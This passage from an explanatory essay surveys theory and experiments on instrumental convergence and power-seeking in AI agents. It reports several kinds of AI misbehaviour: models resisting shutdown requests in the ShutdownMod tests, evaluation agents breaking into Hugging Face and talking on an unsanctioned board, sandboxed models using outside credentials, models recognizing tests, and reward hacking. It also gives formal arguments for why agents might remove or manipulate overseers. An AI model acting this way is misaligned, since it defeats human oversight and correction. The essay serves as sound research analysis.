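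Turner and Tadepalli then consider what learning algorithms would do if the reward depended on the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, explores too poorly to learn how to leave the first room. No reward function of this kind can redirect it to other rooms, because a reward it never encounters can't affect its training. A hypothetical better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room for the key there, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, so swapping their rewards would send it out for the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better than DQN, can probably be redirected to even more outcomes.

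They conclude that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Part of this argument is informal, and they acknowledge that the step from an Atari game to the real world is speculation. But the argument is a good reply to the objection that real agents are never optimal. An agent may miss a route to power because it is too weak to find one, and further improvement would let it find one long before it became optimal.

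It also matters whether the parameters redirect the choice of actions or of outcomes. Suppose a game has five possible moves, and the player will die unless the first move is down. A procedure that is retargetable only over first moves will tend to choose one of the other four, and the player will die. A procedure that is retargetable over later outcomes will tend to choose down, so the player survives. As in Turner's pixel example, the tendency to survive comes from choosing between consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful.

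A system could be retargetable across thousands of tasks and still, like the stubborn player, keep one behavior fixed, such as stopping whenever an authorized person asks. The theorem would then predict no tendency to avoid shutdown when such a person asks. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone can train a capable system to behave this way.

### Do agents aim at reward?

Turner's objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* would apply even to a perfectly trained agent. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not have anything to do with reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes, but it need not want to press the button, just as evolution didn't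 make people want to have as many descendants as possible.

Others disagree about how widely this applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This could happen if a simple training method produces a network that contains its own planner, which might then plan for reward.

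Most of the evidence from language models shows them finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, but this doesn't show that they pursue the score for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step into rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in 8 of 33,000 trials. He still thinks that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seekers spontaneously, but he now considers them more likely than he did in 2022. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned about reward from text, including stories about AI systems that pursue it, so training could strengthen reward-seeking reasoning.

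If Turner is right, the reward function that designers write is a poor guide to what an agent wants. But the argument for instrumental convergence requires only that the agent have some goal that depends on future outcomes. A robot that wants trash in cans can't put any there while the robot is switched off. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the idea, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, so that nobody could change its values against its wishes.

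In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent of this kind some goal consistent with the rewards it received. They prove that, under further simplifying assumptions, an agent that has to choose between shutting down and staying on in a new situation is likely to stay on. So Turner's change of mind mainly affects which goals one should count. One has to ask which goals training tends to produce, rather than what most reward functions favour.

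### Inconsistent agents

An agent that pursues no goal consistently is further from the theorems than one that pursues its goal badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how consistent language models are when they fail. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

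The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, error-incoherence increased with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Within a single question, attempts with more reasoning than usual were also more incoherent than attempts with less, though about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently on nearly every attempt.

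In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The team interprets this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The team expects failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

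The main criticism is of how incoherence is measured. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability p. Its error is 1−p and its variance is p(1−p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Code that passes 99% of the time is therefore almost completely "incoherent", while code that never passes is perfectly "coherent". RobertM makes a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, using a model whose bias is a millionth and whose variance is a thousandth. Nearly all of that model's error is variance, but this is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal that conflicts with ours.

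RobertM also argued that the paper's abstract emphasized the wrong results about model size. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and call the relationship between incoherence and task length their most robust finding.

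According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The extra scatter in that finding could then come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to the multiple-choice results, but it explains less of the programming results, because those tasks have no list of answers to justify.

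Even very inconsistent models may show instrumental convergence. Suppose that the agent with ten places to settle picks a new random goal on every attempt. It will settle in different places, but it will stay on in 90% of attempts, because staying on is useful for most of those goals. A goal that keeps changing during a single attempt would weaken the tendency to stay on. If "off" has a 10% chance of being best each time the goal changes, the agent has only a 35% chance of still being on after ten changes. It would also be worse at gathering resources, since it might abandon an investment before it produced a return.

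Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts, so their results don't show how often a model changes its goal partway through one. Their method also requires a known correct answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

### Experiments on shutdown

Experiments with reinforcement learning agents show that imperfect learning can produce either kind of behaviour. The ordinary agent in Camera Dropbox learned to block the camera. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents learned something closer to indifference about shutdown. The agents moved around a small grid where pressing a button could delay the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues wanted them to perform well at any game length without preferring shorter or longer games, so they used a reward that encourages an agent to vary the length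 it chooses. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both goals.

This is what one would expect from Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted." It is encouraging, but an agent in a grid has far fewer ways to influence its own shutdown than one on a real computer network.

The earliest evidence from language models came from questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) later gave models tools and an unfinished task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

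*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger set of tests, 63,000 in total across seven models. Each test inserted a shutdown request into a record of an agent at work and recorded what the model did next. The requests gave different reasons, such as an emergency elsewhere, a nearly exhausted budget or a cancelled task. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorized operator.

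When the signature check was available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of terminal tasks, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which the request was a fake hidden in a file or database result, so that stopping was the mistake. The terminal tasks gave these results:

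| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

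Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution. Without the signature check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests but obeyed only one fake. Once it could check signatures, it ignored no genuine ones. Gemini was much more obedient without the check, and anyone who could plant text in a file could usually stop it.

Caution can't explain every case. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had verified from the signature that the request was genuine. Kimi postponed one such shutdown because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". In another test, it treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster.

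Some of the results fit the theory. Models resisted least when told in the request that the task had been cancelled, which makes sense if they stay on mainly to finish it. On one set of programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end. An agent may lose more by stopping late, since it is closer to the reward for finishing. But on the terminal tasks, the rate was highest around the middle and lowest at the end.

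Other results suggest less deliberate behavior. On both sets of benchmark tasks, most models that didn't comply kept issuing commands without refusing or asking for a delay. On the programming tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no justification. A model trained to complete tasks might carry on out of habit, without a plan to preserve itself. Biyani and colleagues point out that models' stated reasons don't establish their motives.

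### Incidents in 2026

A more serious case happened outside a planned shutdown test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a brief investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

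Although these agents were not optimal, they gained access and information that nobody had given them, apparently because it would help with their task. This is the clearest example so far of imperfect agents pursuing instrumental goals on a large scale. But the evaluation tested their ability to break into computers, so they didn't have to discover an unfamiliar strategy. METR's account also suggests that they were pursuing a goal within the evaluation, which isn't evidence of a longer-term ambition.

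Anthropic's tests suggest that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program confined. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This drop suggests that gains in capability don't always make models more likely to seek extra access.

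The drop is hard to interpret, however, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Biyani and colleagues' method may help, since outside judges found their tests based on real developer conversations harder to recognize as tests than those based on benchmarks. As long as models can recognize tests, a rate of 3.1% may partly measure how they behave when they think they are being tested.

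## If an agent fits the theorems, does it follow that it will seek power?

Suppose an agent meets every assumption of the theorems. It plans perfectly, sees the whole state of its world, and cares about the distant future as much as the present. Someone who knew its reward function could work out what it would do without the theorems. For someone who doesn't know the reward function, the theorems give the share of rearranged reward functions that favour staying on. To turn that share into a forecast, one also has to know how often designers and training produce each of those reward functions, and how much harm comes with staying on.

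### From "useful" to "catastrophic"

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes both halves of Bostrom's thesis from a stronger claim he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on this claim. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

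An agent in the theorems has a single reward function, which can include scruples as penalties. How well they restrain a far-sighted agent depends on whether the penalties apply once or at every step. Suppose taking power would raise the agent's reward by 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1−γ). If the reward function subtracts 50 once for taking power, the agent refrains until γ reaches 0.98 and takes power above that. If it subtracts 2 at every step on which people lack control, the agent refrains at every γ. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases where achievable gains outweigh an agent's concern for human control. A longer horizon makes swamping easier if the penalty applies once, but not if it lasts as long as the gain.

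Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with values that far off. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize those reasons, but it is weak evidence of what an agent trained on outcomes would do when a forbidden step would help. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had presumably been trained on as much writing about ethics as GPT-4o had, though they did nothing close to disempowering humanity.

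### Does avoiding shutdown lead to disempowering people?

Thorstad's first objection to the theorems is that they concern shutdown. In the usual argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't switch off a system that was already seeking control, but not why the system would seek control in the first place. Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture about resources, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible.

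One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all defer to anyone's suggestion. Each can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer.

An off switch in human hands can create such a contest. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it is on and 0 once it is off, and at each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people switch it off for good. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.999γ). If it could remove that risk by permanently giving up a fraction c of its earnings, its return would be (1−c)/(1−γ). The largest sacrifice worth making is

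c = 0.001γ/(1 − 0.999γ)

| Horizon in steps | Share of earnings worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

A long horizon therefore weakens this objection considerably. An agent that looks ten steps ahead has little reason to take the switch away from people, but one that looks ten thousand steps ahead would give up most of its reward to do so.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without averaging over goals. If an agent regards its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, people's power to override the agent lowers its expected success. Clark concedes that this argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent could reduce the risk of being overridden by removing its overseers, but also by obeying them, making itself indispensable or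 influencing their decisions. An agent that is unsure of its goal may want people to keep the power to override it, because it expects their corrections to help. The agent in the theorems knows its reward function, so it doesn't have this reason to preserve their power.

Clark thinks that even giving an agent the goal of human welfare may not protect human control. Suppose a thousand people out of eight billion can override the agent. If manipulating them harms nobody else, even destroying all of their welfare would lower the total by only about one part in eight million. An agent that adds up welfare would accept that loss for a slightly larger gain elsewhere.

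### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that the danger may be easy to fix. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which each state leads directly to every other and none leads out. The states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems then imply that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

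In the example with nine other places to stay, suppose Dreamland has m states with independent random rewards. An average-reward maximizer settles there with probability m/(m+9), which is 10% for one state, 50% for nine and 91% for ninety-one. If one entrance leads to Dreamland and one to the other nine places, an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to take either, whatever m is. So a longer horizon makes the agent more likely to choose a large Dreamland, which strengthens the objection.

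If Turner and colleagues accept the result, designers could prevent the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. If all the Dreamland states have the same reward, they count as a single state, and the share falls back to 10%. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the style of argument used to show that shutdown is unpopular. The number of options in a region now depends on which differences the agent cares about, and the layout of the environment doesn't determine that.

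The reply is still plausible, because the goals people train agents to pursue usually concern the outside world, not the number of imaginary sheep. But this claim about trained goals needs its own evidence.

Dreamland would also be less secure in practice than on a graph, because the computer running it would be in the outside world, where someone could unplug it. A far-sighted agent that wanted to spend a long time in Dreamland would have a reason to secure the computer first, and an average-reward maximizer would lose nothing by the delay.

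### Goals the agent doesn't have

Thorstad's third objection is the most serious. He assigns rewards of 3 to End, 2 each to L1 and L2, 1 each to R1 and R2, and 0 to the other states in the eight-state graph. The agent goes to End because it maximizes the rewards it has, even though it would go elsewhere under most rearrangements of these numbers.

The count of rearrangements would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with rearranged rewards, but Thorstad denies that a high count shows it could. He uses his own values as an example, with helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding the options of blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500 raises the share of rearrangements that favour harming her from a half to three quarters, but doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

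A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose training produces the intended reward function, under which the agent accepts shutdown, with probability w. Otherwise, it produces a random one, and 90% of those favour avoiding shutdown. Then

P(agent avoids shutdown) = 0.9 × (1 − w)

This is 45% if w is 0.5 and 0.9% if w is 0.99. The theorems supply the factor of 0.9 in this calculation. A longer horizon can change that factor, but it doesn't answer the objection, because w has to come from evidence about design and training.

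In his earlier working paper, Thorstad argues that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. This is fair, but his examples don't establish that w is close to 1, and even 0.9% would be alarming for a system capable of taking over.

### How far do random desires get?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the random draw and asks how much follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires give a number to every complete way the world could go. The numbers are independent of one another and symmetric around the same average. In any one-off choice, two given acts are then equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three biases:

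- **Leaving less to chance.** If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(p1² + p2² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for an even gamble among four. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best option, and also more often the worst.
- **Keeping her desires.** Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that would make her choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values and changing them gives her only one. If all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.
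- **Having more choices later.** Each day, Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next. With ten prizes of independent random value, she takes the first one only a tenth of the time.

The third bias grows with the horizon. Sia waits half the time with two prizes and 99% of the time with a hundred.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. In one of his examples, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so Sia is biased towards playing. A future without humans might also contain fewer choices, since agents force decisions on one another. A bias may also be small. For example, someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to choose either.

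These results depend on letting Sia have separate desires about every detail of the world, including her own actions. Turner's pixel-flipping agent showed no convergence under a similar assumption. Gallow defends the assumption by pointing out that an agent that loves calculating digits of π may not want to stop to disempower humanity. But agents with real goals usually value similar worlds alike. If Sia cared only about how many digits had been calculated by the end of the year, worlds with the same number of digits would be equally good to her, and extra computers would help in most situations. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow said that an early step can be better for opening up more choices but worse for making the future less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

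Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Power without summed rewards

Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and gives a utility only to the final outcome. The utilities are random, and the distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules no combination out. A position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. There are several ways to make "wider" precise:

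| Position A compared with position B | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More often than B |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Practically always |
| A offers more than B after relabelling the outcomes | At least as often as B |
| A extends a relabelled copy of B's range in every direction | More often than B |

Survival fits the first row if a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit the second row if they help with every goal.

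An agent can therefore be subject to instrumental convergence without resembling a reinforcement learner. A character that a language model imitates may never have received a reward, but it would fit Tarsney's framework if it chose consistently to bring about a final outcome. The framework has no discount rate, but the agent still has to look ahead, because power is useful only for later choices.

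The limitation is that many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With utilities of 1 for outcomes the agent likes and 0 for the rest, the expected utilities are:

| Agent | Position A | Position B |
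|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes only one | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one outcome it finds bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it finds good. Tarsney proved that, without more information about the distribution of goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Turner's POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards.

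Tarsney's results are more informative where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose an agent's utilities for ten outcomes are spread evenly from 0.09 to 0.91. If it has no control and all ten are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5, so it would gamble on absolute power as long as the chance of ending up with the worst outcome was below 50%. If it could already secure a utility of 0.8, it would accept a risk of only about 13%. Tarsney expects convergence to be relatively uninformative in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such control and seeking it has substantial downsides. He also stresses that the goals of real agents needn't be anything like random.

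### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar replace the random draw with one that training constrains. They assume an agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The agent's training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which its actions in training were best.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end were therefore both goals that fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

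Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar state from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. Changing the rewards of unfamiliar states doesn't affect what was best in training, so one can swap them and stay within the training-compatible set. Ignoring ties, the proof goes as follows:

1. Shutting down earns a reward r_off once. Some other state earns r on each visit, and the agent can keep returning to it. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted.
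2. If shutdown is optimal, r_off is at least rV. When γ is high enough that V is above 1, r_off must be larger than r.
3. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state now earns r_off × V, which is more than the r that the agent would get for shutting down. The agent carries on.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

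The horizon determines which states count towards n. If the agent can stay in a state that takes d steps longer to reach than shutdown, V is γ^d/(1−γ), and it exceeds 1 under these conditions:

| Extra steps to reach the state | γ must be above | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 190 |

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expects only penalties would want to shut down. It also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set, but CoinRun is evidence against this. Training did not constrain the rewards in the altered levels at all, so an agent with a random compatible goal would have had arbitrary preferences there, whereas the real agent behaved in a much more orderly way.

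However, the conclusion doesn't require a uniform draw, only that training doesn't favour shutdown over the other unfamiliar states. Developers can try to change this by including shutdown in training. Those situations are then no longer new, and the set no longer includes any goal under which the agent should have resisted. The proof doesn't establish whether the agent would also accept a kind of shutdown it had never encountered.

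### Does long-run reward in training produce far-sighted goals?

The γ in this proof belongs to the goal the agent has learned, which may look further or less far ahead than its training did. Suppose training rewards the low-battery robot over a long period, and it learns to recharge. If its learned goal is to pick up dirt, that goal's γ must be above about 0.755, because otherwise the robot would have kept cleaning. Training has ruled out lower values for this goal, but it can't distinguish 0.76 from 0.9999. Longer tasks raise the minimum γ without setting a maximum, which is a reason to expect far-sighted goals to become more likely.

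But a robot that simply likes being at the charger when its battery is low would behave the same way while looking only a few minutes ahead. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes a worrying version of this, in which a model comes to value knowledge, power or resources because they accompanied reward in training. It might then seek power even when power served no further goal. Long tasks could encourage this, since they give knowledge, power and resources more time to lead to reward.

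A model's goals might also extend past the end of an episode. Carlsmith, in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, suggests that goals may not have time limits by default, so developers would have to do extra work to make a model indifferent to later events. They may also not want that indifference. A company that rewards decisions that look good for long-term profit could get a model that wants long-term profit itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* adds that wanting reward now and wanting reward in later episodes are very similar motives, so a model could easily drift from one to the other, and training may do little to prevent it.

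*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training might strengthen a harmful long-term goal. If a model with such a goal predicts that its supervisors will penalize bad behaviour, it behaves well and earns high reward, and training reinforces the goal. But a model with the goal of helping could earn the same reward. The mechanism explains how a harmful goal could survive training, but not why it would arise more often than a good one.

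*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reward-seeking, habits tied to particular contexts, and almost any long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out how an AI might change its goals by reflecting on them. A commenter on the original asked how the model applies to an AI that keeps learning after release. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would keep learning in this way, so selection would never stop for them.

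The experiments so far don't answer the question. The training that Alparslan and colleagues studied gave the model little reason to gather resources, and the MONA experiments measured reward hacking only within the training environments. A more direct test would train some copies of a model over short horizons and others over long ones, then put them all in unfamiliar situations where preparing for the distant future means giving something up now.
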